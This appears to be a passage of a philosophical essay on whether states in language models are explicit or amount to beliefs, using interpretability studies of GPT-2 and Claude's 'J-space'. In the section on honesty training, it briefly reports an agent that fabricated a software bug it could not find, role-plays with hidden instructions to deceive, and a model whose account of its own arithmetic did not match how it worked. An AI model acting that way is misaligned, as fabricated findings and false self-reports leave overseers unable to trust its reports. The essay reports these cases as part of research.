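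Some of this is avoidable. A slight dependence on a state doesn't make a head its consumer, and removing candidates until the attention fails is a strict test of which states a head does consume. It reduced thousands of candidates for each head to about 154 signals for a whole sentence. A content also has to explain something, especially errors. Wang and colleagues wrote short passages that repeat both names. In one, John and Mary go shopping, a second sentence says that Mary enjoyed her day, and the last sentence stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name, in this case "John", 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Both results make sense if the signal is about which name the text has repeated and the model treats repeated names as wrong answers. A list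 of which heads affect which wouldn't predict these results. Wang and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand what the heads do in these sentences.

This defence is less convincing for single heads. The backup heads contribute little to the task until the name-mover heads fail, and a head that matters in one task may be idle in another. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) reports that the roles of individual heads in language models depend on their interactions with other heads. If so, what must be true for a head to do its job may depend on what the other heads are doing, and a small group of heads would often be a better choice of consumer. Even then, there will be many consumers, and 154 signals is still a lot for choosing between two names. It seems best to accept, much as with the vasopressin example, that contents of this kind are common and that a state needs little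 to have one. They would be objectionable if we treated each as something the model believes, because belief requires a good deal more.

### A proposition or a cue?

Head 9.9 gets something much like "ignore the first name" from the final word. This sounds more like an instruction than a claim, and instructions aren't true or false. In "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), Millikan argued that the simplest representations both describe the world and direct behavior. A hen's food call means that there is food here and also brings her chicks to it, without their separately deciding what to do. The signal to head 9.9 could likewise mean both that the first name is the repeated one and that the head should attend elsewhere.

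The descriptive half of the signal is a proposition in the minimal sense that it can be true or false. But it leaves out almost everything the sentence says, such as who gave what to whom. The part of the signal that matters most doesn't even include which name was repeated. Head 9.9 can use the signal only to direct attention. Millikan also pointed out that people can combine their beliefs to reach new conclusions and can deny as well as affirm, while bees can do neither with their dances. These experiments give no evidence that head 9.9 can do either with its signal.

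Some signals are even less like propositions. Franco and Crovella found control signals that make heads attend to the first token of a text, which heads often do when they have no useful information to move. Such a signal seems to work as an off switch, and it is hard to say what it could represent correctly or incorrectly.

Richer facts could in principle guide a head. In the answer sheets, for example, a head might attend to earlier statements whose vectors mark them as true and copy information from them. The mark would then be explicit for that head, even if a neighbouring head discarded it. None of these studies of heads tested for such a signal.

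A sentence and its translation express the same proposition, so comparing languages is another way to judge how close a head's signals come to propositions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced name completion in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model, and found that it reused many of the same components across languages. When the traces were grouped by their signals, they divided first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping the most. Across the six pairs of languages, a very small sample, the difference between signals correlated strongly with the difference in syntax (0.83) and with how distantly the languages are related (0.88). Within English, the signals in Pythia-160M differed mainly according to which of fifteen phrasings the researchers had used, even where the facts that settled the answer were the same.

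## Must the output layer be able to read a state for it to be explicit?

One might give the output layer a special status and count a fact as explicit in a network only if the network can put it into words. One reason is that someone who uses GPT-2 small sees only the words produced through its output layer, not what its attention heads do with their signals. Another is that people judge one another's knowledge largely by what they say.

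### Knowing something and being able to report it

Psychologists often define explicit knowledge as whatever a person can report when asked. Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters, some of which followed the rules of an artificial grammar, and told them whether they had sorted the strings correctly. People who could state a rule and applied it to new strings had explicit knowledge of the grammar, while those who sorted new strings consistently but couldn't state a rule had only implicit knowledge. The contrast is starker in *blindsight*, where some patients with damage to the visual cortex can often tell whether something is in front of them, although they sincerely report seeing nothing.

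But people can also express knowledge without words. A person who hears a noise can often point to its source more precisely than they could describe the direction, and it would be odd to call that knowledge implicit. This is less of a problem for a language model, which can act only by producing tokens. Another problem is that a network may be able to report a fact from a state its output layer can't read, because every layer that processes the question and composes the answer may contribute to the report, whereas the output layer only multiplies one vector by a matrix.

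### The direct path to the output

Every layer of GPT-2 small adds something to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum. If x₀ is the vector at the start and d₆ is what the sixth layer adds, then:

x₁₂ = x₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₂

scores = U · norm(x₁₂)

U is the output matrix, and norm rescales the final vector to a standard size. Apart from the rescaling, the matrix acts on each term of the sum separately, so d₆ contributes U · d₆ to the scores even if no later component responds to it. The sixth layer also affects the scores indirectly, by changing what later layers add.

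The *logit lens* makes use of the direct path. Researchers take the vector x₆, skip the remaining layers, and compute U · norm(x₆), which ranks the vocabulary as if the model had stopped there. (Logits are the scores before the model turns them into probabilities.) The *tuned lens* first passes the vector through a matrix A₆ and adds a constant vector b₆:

U · norm(A₆ · x₆ + b₆)

Researchers train A₆ and b₆, and a separate pair for every other layer, so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

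Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They number its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt, the model had to infer "Mars" before it could answer "red". The logit lens returned both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks, if at all.

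An early layer can represent something even if the logit lens gives a meaningless result there. Suppose that a state has two numbers and that the output matrix's row for "spider" is (0, 1), so the "spider" score depends only on the second number. An early layer marks the presence of a spider by writing (3, 0), and the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. A later layer then adds the first number to the second, which makes the state (3, 3) and the score 3. The early state already marked the spider, but in a format that the later layer could read and the output matrix couldn't.

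A meaningful result from the tuned lens also doesn't show that the layer represents the word in question. Inferring this would repeat the readout fallacy, because the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output and may do some of the later layers' computation itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because it adds the same vector for every input.

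### Writing where the output matrix is blind

A state can also influence the output even if the output matrix can't read it. The output matrix of GPT-2 small, unlike a single attention head, has enough rows to respond to every dimension of the vector, but its response along some directions is so weak that a change there hardly affects any word's score.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes hidden units in the last layer of GPT-2 small that write mostly along directions that have almost no direct effect through the output matrix. It reports similar units in a larger model, LLaMA2 7B. For each unit, the researchers calculated the share of what it writes that lies along these directions. The units with the largest shares also affected the model's output most through the rescaling step.

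The rescaling divides the final vector by its length. Suppose that a unit adds a vector n that the output matrix ignores. Leaving out some constants, the scores become:

U · norm(x + n) ≈ (|x| / |x + n|) · U · norm(x)

Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of the words stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together. If three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If n doubles the length of the vector, the scores fall to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%.

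Training plausibly gave these units the job of lowering the model's confidence when it would otherwise be too high. If so, n represents something like "this prediction is less reliable than the scores suggest", and the model benefits from it only when that is true. The matrix can't be the consumer, because it doesn't respond to n. The rescaling step does respond, but only to the total length of the vector, so any other vector that lengthened x equally would have the same effect. It is an even more passive reader than the kidney. If "the output layer" means the matrix alone, these units clearly produce a state that affects the output but that the output layer can't read. If it includes the rescaling, the output layer does respond to the state, but that response could never produce a word about it.

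### Answers that a model hardly ever gives

A network may also contain an answer that it almost never produces. *Inside-Out* (2025) separates a model's *external* knowledge, which it expresses in its outputs, from its *internal* knowledge, which researchers can recover from inside it. When tested on factual questions they had to answer from memory, all the models in the study had hidden knowledge, meaning more internal knowledge than external, though to varying degrees. In extreme cases, researchers could identify the right answer perfectly from a model's internal states, yet the model was very unlikely to give that answer even once in repeated sampling.

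Ranking an answer highly and producing it are different tasks. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of one in 100,000. Someone who samples a thousand answers has only about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a probe that compares candidate answers could still rank it first every time.

Hidden knowledge is mainly evidence about what probes can read, so it is weaker evidence against output priority than it seems. Recognizing an answer is also different from recalling it, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list. If the state that identifies the right answer forms only after someone has put that answer into the text, it may not exist while the model is composing its own answer. In that case, the model's failure to give the right answer wouldn't show that the output layer is unable to read the state.

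### States on the way to words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, whether or not it does so in the present text. Their *Jacobian lens* replaces the learned map of the tuned lens with a measurement of cause and effect. They make a small change to the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how much the final vector changes at that position and at every later one. A matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

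J = average of ∂x_final(t′) / ∂x_ℓ(t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens(x_ℓ) = softmax(U · norm(J · x_ℓ))

The softmax step turns scores into probabilities.

In the example with two numbers, raising the first number by 1 raises the final value of the second by 1, so the lens reads "spider" along the direction (1, 1) and gives the state (3, 0) a score of 3. If the later layer added the first number to the second in only a quarter of contexts, the average effect would be 0.25 and the direction would be (0.25, 1). The lens therefore measures how strongly a state tends to lead to a word across many contexts. It also registers words that the model might produce later, because it includes later positions.

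This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so if any combination of these directions counted, every state would count as verbalizable. Gurnee and colleagues allow only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of these combinations the *J-space*. Any state is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

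The most telling experiments swap one concept for another. In one, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens found "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each vector contained and swapped the two amounts, without changing the component perpendicular to both directions. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6". On fifty such two-step questions, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

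Since the lens selects directions by their influence on words, this success might show only that those directions are powerful. So Gurnee and colleagues also computed each concept's vector from average activations and split it into its J-space part and the remainder. They swapped each part separately, then swapped the remainder again while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their usual values.

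| Task | Share of variation in the J-space part | Success with the J-space part | Success with the remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the first task, success meant that the new item reached the model's top five candidates, and in the second that the new answer ranked first. The small J-space part produced most of the effect in both. Much of the remainder's effect also went through the J-space, since holding the J-space fixed removed it. This makes a dormant pathway less likely, because it shows that a change outside the J-space normally reaches the answer through the J-space.

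### Writing Spanish without "Spanish"

A model can depend on the J-space for one task and not for another, even when both tasks depend on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude eight short passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the currency before the euro, it answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence they had inserted. The lens found the word "Spanish" about equally often whichever task the model was doing, so finding a word in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task.

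In another case, the J-space didn't contain the length of a line until a question called for it. To continue a passage whose lines have a certain width, Claude has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. During this task the lens showed no numbers, and changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties along the lens's directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same change turned the answer "46" into "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S", although the model never output a number.

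Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Performance hardly dropped on tasks such as judging a text's sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. The model also did much better at arithmetic problems when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

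So the fact that a passage is in Spanish seems to have at least two vehicles in Claude. Components that name the language or infer something from it use one, and components that keep the text in Spanish use the other. This resembles a person who can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, except that Claude can also report that the passage is in Spanish.

### What the lens misses

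The lens has one direction per token, so it is poor at finding concepts that take several tokens. It found "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot", and an experimental version built from whole words did better. The lens also doesn't show how the words it returns are connected. If it returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", the state may represent that spiders have eight legs, or the three concepts may be there for separate reasons. The swaps give some evidence of a connection, since replacing the spider changes the number of legs, but the lens itself identifies only concepts, so its output is not enough to show that a proposition is explicit in the J-space.

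Gurnee and colleagues also don't know whether the first third of the layers contains little that Claude could verbalize, or whether the lens fails to read it. In the last few layers, the J-space switches from intermediate results to the word the model is about to produce, and they say they drew this boundary partly after seeing the results. They also can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

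The paper compares the J-space to the *global workspace*, which some neuroscientists believe makes information conscious by making it available to many specialized processes in the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, criticized the comparison in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He objects that Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from a model's disposition to report, so it is no surprise that what they find with it is reportable. He also cites someone else's early analysis of open models, in which the models lacked Sonnet 4.5's sharp division into three groups of layers, though he advises against relying on it heavily.

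Hoel's first objection is right about the experiments in which the model names something it has thought of. It is weaker against the others, because the lens's construction does not guarantee that replacing "spider" with "ant" will yield "6", or that replacing "Spanish" with "French" will change the currency and leave the writing unchanged. A sharp division between groups of layers matters for the comparison with the brain, but a fact can be explicit for a component without one.

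Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who found the "mine" and "yours" directions in the Othello network, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and considers the evidence for a store of intermediate results compelling. He is less sure of the finer details. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes "spider" before "eight". On some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective, possibly because a model sometimes computes both in parallel, so the order may not hold for every model.

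### Reportable by whom?

The Jacobian lens implies a much larger reader than the output layer alone. Its matrix J approximates the average effect of all the layers after layer ℓ, at the present position and later ones. If the lens finds "spider" at layer 50, the remaining half of the model tends to turn that state into the word. The output layer may be unable to get "spider" from the state directly, which is why the logit lens often fails where the Jacobian lens succeeds. Nanda notes that a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to the present position does only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. Most of the full lens's advantage comes from words that the model might produce later.

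By the working definition, the spider may be explicit at layer 50 for a component in the next layer that uses it to find the number of legs. It is not explicit there for the output layer, because other components would have to convert the state first. The model as a whole can also report the spider, but that doesn't determine how many stages the report would take.

Report and further inference can depend on different layers too. In one task that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the model needed the J-space directions of earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it. Naming it required the directions of later layers. Two states that the lens labels with the same word can therefore have different consumers.

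In the final layers, the lens mostly finds the next token. When Claude copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while following an instruction to think about citrus fruits, the middle layers contained "orange" and the last ones contained "edly", the rest of the word it was copying. "The next token is *edly*" is the kind of proposition that is explicit for the output layer, but it is of little use for working out anything else.

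### The case for putting the output first

Training measures success only by the final prediction, but this doesn't imply that the output layer must be able to read the states that other consumers use, even if it gives those consumers their functions. Natural selection favored frogs that left more offspring, yet the frog's signal is about food, and the mechanisms that produce offspring don't read it.

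A better argument is that what the model can say is closely tied to what it can use. Gurnee and colleagues calculated that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers amplified the lens's directions by up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads was also unusually good at copying these directions from one position to another. Disabling these heads, about 1% of those in the middle layers, reduced the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads didn't lower the rate, and neither change affected ordinary next-word prediction much.

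Nanda suggests why states that many components use should line up with words. A concept such as basketball may come from many sources and serve many purposes, so it helps if all the components involved use the same direction for it. Any direction would work, but some of those components will eventually make the model say "basketball". Over many training steps, the components may come to use the direction that leads to the word because it is the one that different texts have in common. Gurnee and colleagues add that a language model acts only through words, and predict that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

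The researchers tested the link between report and use by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect. They had it work on ten thousand tasks and interrupted each one with a question that invited reflection, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained the model only on its answers to these questions, which drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had fabricated one. The model had to write a progress report, which an automatic grader scored for dishonesty from 0 to 1. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after it. When the researchers removed 176 J-space directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's average rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference.

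Here, training a model on what it would say also changed what it did when nobody asked. Reporting and acting must have shared some states, so a change made for one consumer also affected the other. In a second test, which used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement, so some of it depended on something else.

### The case against

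Given these results, reportability is a good guide to which states have many consumers, but it isn't a good definition of explicitness, because a state with a single consumer can be explicit for that consumer. Nanda expects that when one circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, the two may not use the shared direction. The signal that makes head 9.9 in GPT-2 small avoid the first name may be of this kind, and we have no reason to expect it to also make the model say "first". If a state had to be reportable to be explicit, this signal would not be explicit, even if the head used it directly.

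The line-length case supports the same conclusion. Some components in Claude break lines at the right place, and they can do this in the normal way only if the model has the count right. It would be strange to say that the model represents the count only when someone asks about it. The experiments don't establish that the count is *explicit* for those components, since nobody has shown that they can use it in one stage. But whether they can doesn't depend on whether Claude can report the count.

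Even the theory that inspired Gurnee and colleagues doesn't give speech priority. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) why experiments on people rely on verbal report. Information that enters the brain's workspace becomes available to many processes, including those that produce speech, so a report is a useful sign that the information has spread. Dehaene and Naccache regard the J-space as a close counterpart to this workspace in several respects. But they note that transformers lack the sustained loops of activity found in the brain, and that Gurnee and colleagues haven't fully established the sudden, all-or-nothing entry that the theory predicts.

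Reports can also be wrong about the processing they describe. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by the same group at Anthropic, in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it got the sum. Pranav Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, reports a similar mismatch in a forum comment on the J-space paper. When he inserted concepts into the language model Llama-70B outside its J-space, he says, the model denied noticing anything, although the inserted material still had effects. This is one person's informal result and would need a proper study to support it. If it holds up, asking a model what it represents would miss states that its components are using at the time.

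## Does reader-relativity rescue the idea that networks have distinct beliefs?

Asking a model what it believes won't settle whether it has beliefs, because its reports about its own processing can be wrong. Ramsey and colleagues inspected Network A, their small classifier of statements about animals, and found no part that stored only the proposition that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. But a component of the network may be able to pick out a state that an observer can't find by inspecting the weights.

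### What the output unit can read

The output unit of Network A receives one number from each of the four hidden units. When the input is "Dogs have fur", these numbers are 21, 75, 73 and 12. The unit multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds the products and a constant:

total = u₁·h₁ + u₂·h₂ + u₃·h₃ + u₄·h₄ + c

If the total is high, the unit's output is close to 1, which means "true". The unit passes the three tests for a consumer. It takes the hidden activations as input, training adjusted it together with the hidden units, and it gives the right answer in the normal way only if the pattern correctly separates true propositions from false ones. It also needs just one stage of processing, so the pattern makes something explicit for it.

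But the pattern doesn't make it explicit that dogs have fur. The unit responds only to the total, so it can't distinguish this pattern from another with the same total, and "Cats have paws" may well produce such a pattern. For this reader the pattern represents only something like "the proposition at the input is true". A researcher might be able to tell from the four numbers which animal the input was about, but no part of the network has to be able to.

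Reader-relativity affects an objection that Ramsey and colleagues discuss. Some critics suggested that each proposition has its own code because each produces its own point in the four-dimensional space of hidden activations. The points are distinct, but most of the differences between them don't affect the output unit's response. They could matter only if the unit had a further task, such as naming the animal.

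The output unit takes h₁ as input, but no component takes the weights as input. The weight u₁ helps determine how the output unit responds to h₁, so with another value for u₁ the unit would be a different reader of the same state. Back-propagation does take the weights as input, but it is a program outside the network that treats each weight as a number to adjust, and it stops when training ends. By the working definition, then, no proposition that the network stores in its weights is explicit for any of its components. The network stores the information that dogs have fur tacitly, as a calculator's circuits store the rules of addition.

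### Beliefs that nobody is using

You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. Philosophers call such a belief *standing* and a belief that is active in someone's present thinking *occurrent*. Ramsey and colleagues use the kangaroo example to argue that activation patterns can't be beliefs, because people hold many beliefs at once, for years, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time, and only while it processes an input.

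The second half of this argument applies to Network A but not to a transformer. GPT-2 small has many activation vectors at once, and its attention heads can keep reading the vectors of earlier tokens as the text grows. An occurrent state can therefore last as long as the text remains in the model's input, though still not for years.

Some critics therefore identified a standing belief with a *disposition* to produce an activation pattern. Just as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water, Network A is disposed to produce a certain pattern when given "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last but deny that they can act separately, as beliefs can. Inspector Clouseau, for example, may conclude that the butler is lying because of his belief about the hotel, without relying on his belief about the train. Ramsey and colleagues argue that in a network like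 theirs, the disposition behind one pattern is inseparable from those behind all the others.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sees no reason why standing and occurrent beliefs should have the same explanation. A network's weights and learning history may explain its standing beliefs, and its current activations may explain its occurrent ones. She adds that the classical theory of mind explains standing beliefs no better. A person has too many standing beliefs for each to have its own symbol, so Fodor required explicit symbols only for contents that take part in a mental episode. Classicists treat the rest as dispositions, and in Egan's view they haven't explained how such a disposition comes to affect someone's thinking.

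Egan's division agrees with the consumer test's result for Network A, where activations have a reader and weights are part of a reader. The division leaves open whether one stored fact can have an effect while the others have none.

### Two facts in four weights

Ramsey and colleagues argue that reader-relativity can't rescue the idea that networks have distinct beliefs, because the same weights store all the facts and the network uses those weights every time. In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel offered a counterexample, a small network meant to show that representations can share nodes and connections without all being causally active together. Eliminativists replied that the parts of this model that acted separately weren't truly distributed.

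An even smaller example helps to judge the dispute. Suppose that part of Clouseau's memory is a matrix with four weights. The cue (1, 1) asks about the hotel, and the right answer is (2, 4), which means that it is closed. The cue (1, −1) asks about the train, and the right answer is (4, −2), which means that it is out of service. The following weights give both answers:

| Weight | Share from the hotel fact | Share from the train fact | Total |
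|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Top right | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For the hotel cue, the matrix computes 3·1 − 1·1 = 2 and 1·1 + 3·1 = 4, which is the correct answer. The calculation uses all four weights, and each weight contains a share of both facts. But the train fact contributes nothing to the output, because its shares cancel: 2 − 2 = 0 and −1 + 1 = 0. If the input is a times the hotel cue plus b times the train cue, the output is a times the hotel answer plus b times the train answer, so a and b measure how much each fact contributed to that output.

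Clouseau can also forget one fact, as Henry did when he forgot where the car keys were. Subtracting the train shares changes all four weights, to 1, 1, 2 and 2. The hotel cue still gives (2, 4), but the train cue now gives (0, 0), so the network has lost only the train fact.

The example also helps with a problem for Andy Clark, who proposed testing whether a belief caused an action by asking whether the person would have acted without it. Stich answered in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Clouseau might have reasoned from the train belief but, without it, would have reached the same conclusion from the hotel belief. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the train belief as a cause. In the matrix, we can look at a and b instead of asking what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who disable the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small face the same problem, because backup heads can take over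 the job those heads do on ordinary runs.

The example works because the two cues are at right angles, so neither activates the other's fact. The inputs of Network A overlap. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units, six of which they share. Asking the network about fur therefore also partly cues what it learned about paws, and there may be no clear answer as to which stored fact was responsible. Ramsey and colleagues may well be right about Network A, but their finding doesn't hold for every network that stores many facts in the same weights. Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored data, it arises because the cues overlap, not because each fact is spread over many weights. The matrix suggests that even overlap is harmless if the cues are distinct enough.

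The matrix also supports the eliminativist in one way. If the cues were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four weights would give the answers (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The same weights could store the facts about the hotel and the train or a different pair, depending on which cues the rest of the network sends and what later components do with the answers. A search of the weights alone, such as Ramsey and colleagues made, would therefore miss even facts that act separately.

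### Do two networks share a belief?

Ramsey and colleagues also argued that networks storing the same fact have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. Clark answered with evidence from NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. When researchers grouped its hidden activation patterns by similarity (*cluster analysis*), the patterns for vowels formed one large group and those for consonants another. Copies that started from different random weights ended up with quite different weights but nearly the same groups. So networks can share a structure in their activations even when their weights have no structure in common.

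Paul Smolensky also defended belief, in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology*. He looked for the shared kinds in the geometry of vectors. A network with no hidden units shows how this can work. If w is its weight vector and x is the vector for "Dogs have fur", the network classifies this proposition as true whenever:

w · x > t

Here t is a fixed threshold. The weight vectors that satisfy this condition fill one side of a flat boundary. A network that learned sixteen propositions and one that learned seventeen can both lie on that side, and the set they belong to is not chaotic. With hidden units the boundary is not flat, so the description is more complicated.

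Stich and Ted Warfield defended the original argument against both of them in *Reply to Clark and Smolensky* (1991). Clark's evidence has a gap, because the NETtalk copies learned from the same examples, whereas two people who both believe that dogs have fur have had very different experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, Laakso and Cottrell later found strongly similar activation patterns in networks of different designs, but these too had learned the same task. Calvo Garzón has argued that two people's patterns for "grandmother" would be very different, because they know different things about their grandmothers. Smolensky's approach doesn't identify an inner state that causes the network's answer, because the weights lying on the right side of the boundary just means that the network classifies the proposition as true.

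Clark's answer depends on a reader, though he doesn't mention one. Cluster analysis measures distances between patterns, but a distance matters to the network only if some component responds differently because of it. In Network A, two patterns could lie close together and still fall on opposite sides of the output unit's cut-off. In NETtalk, the groups are meaningful because the output units turn similar patterns into similar sounds. Smolensky's geometry describes the reader itself, since w is the set of weights the output unit applies to its input. It therefore accounts only for standing beliefs.

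A consumer theory suggests a looser comparison, on which two networks share a kind of state if each has a state that makes the same proposition explicit for a consumer with a similar job, whatever their units and weights. Ramsey and colleagues wanted a kind that connectionist theory itself could describe, but Egan argues that this requirement is too strong. The biochemical structure that makes up the gene for sickle-cell anaemia probably isn't a significant kind in biochemistry, yet molecular geneticists still say that the gene causes the disease.

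### Where the Space Needle is

The matrix in Clouseau's memory is a miniature of what a feed-forward block does. Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed this out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). If hidden unit m has input weights kₘ (its key) and output weights vₘ (its value), the block adds the following to the running vector x:

block(x) = Σₘ f(kₘ · x) · vₘ

The function f keeps a unit mostly silent unless its key matches the vector.

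Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues scrambled the vectors for the subject, then restored the model's states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, mattered most. Geva and colleagues traced the next steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations* (2023). The early blocks add many facts about the subject to its vector. Information about which attribute is needed reaches the last position, where an attention head extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

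Before the block acts, the vector at "Needle" identifies the building, and the block responds to that in one stage. The vector does not yet link the building with Seattle. That association is in the block's keys and values, which are part of the reader. After the block acts, the vector contains the link, and an attention head can use it in one stage. The block has turned a tacit association into a state that a later component can consume. The standing belief and the occurrent one, if we call them beliefs, therefore have different locations and explanations, as Egan proposed. Even the occurrent state may be less than a proposition, because it may only link the building with Seattle while the sentence supplies the relation "is in".

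Meng and colleagues also changed individual facts. In simplified form, their edit picks out the pattern k with which a block's hidden units respond to the subject, and changes the matrix W that turns this pattern into an output:

W ← W + (v − W · k) kᵀ / (k · k)

Now k produces the new answer v, and any pattern at right angles to k gives the same output as before. After such an edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. In this setting, the seventeenth proposition, which made Network B differ from Network A everywhere, would be a single known change spread over many weights. This is close to the hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would seriously undermine their argument.

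Two later results weaken the comparison. Hase, Bansal and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where tracing locates a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit. Researchers may therefore override a fact without having found where the network stored it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits carry over to questions that depend on the changed fact. For example, a model edited to name a different British prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. Edited models recalled the new facts but often failed such questions.

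Unedited models have similar gaps. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but, when given her name, could not usually name her son. We would expect this from a matrix that responds to a cue in one direction. A person who believes that Mary is Tom's mother normally believes that Tom is Mary's son, so a stored association that only one cue can reach plays at most part of the role of a standing belief.

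### In the system or for it

Steiner distinguishes representations *in* a system from representations *for* it. For example, states of the visual system that a person never becomes aware of are in the person but not for the person. Similarly, the signal that steers head 9.9 of GPT-2 small away from the first name is in the model, but it isn't a belief of the model just because it is explicit for one head. The same is true of an Othello network's unit that detects one legal move.

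To get from a component to the system we need to know what a state must do to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), which a state can meet to different degrees:

- *Accuracy*: on subjects that the model should know about, the state usually matches the truth.
- *Coherence*: the states for related claims fit together, so that the model doesn't mark both a claim and its negation as true.
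- *Uniformity*: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model's outputs depend on the state in the way that a belief would lead us to expect.

Probes for truth show why accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, the same two philosophers found that probes trained to recognize true statements often failed on negated versions of similar statements. Such a probe may have found something that correlates with truth in its training examples, such as how commonplace a statement sounds.

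The board representation in the Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but the network deals with only one subject, so the uniformity criterion hardly applies. Head 9.9's signal also meets the use criterion. It is unclear whether the signal meets the coherence criterion, since there is no evidence that the model can deny what the signal represents.

Three of the criteria concern how a state relates to the facts and to other states. The fourth, the use criterion, leaves open what uses the state, so a theory of readers can add to it. A state that one head uses in one kind of sentence meets this criterion much more weakly than a state that many components use for many purposes.

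In *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler, and not only by the concepts they represent. His central challenge is *thought logging*, building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes over time. A log of everything that is explicit for at least one component would be nearly useless, because attention heads exchange so many signals even within one sentence. A useful log would need a rule for which states count as the system's own.

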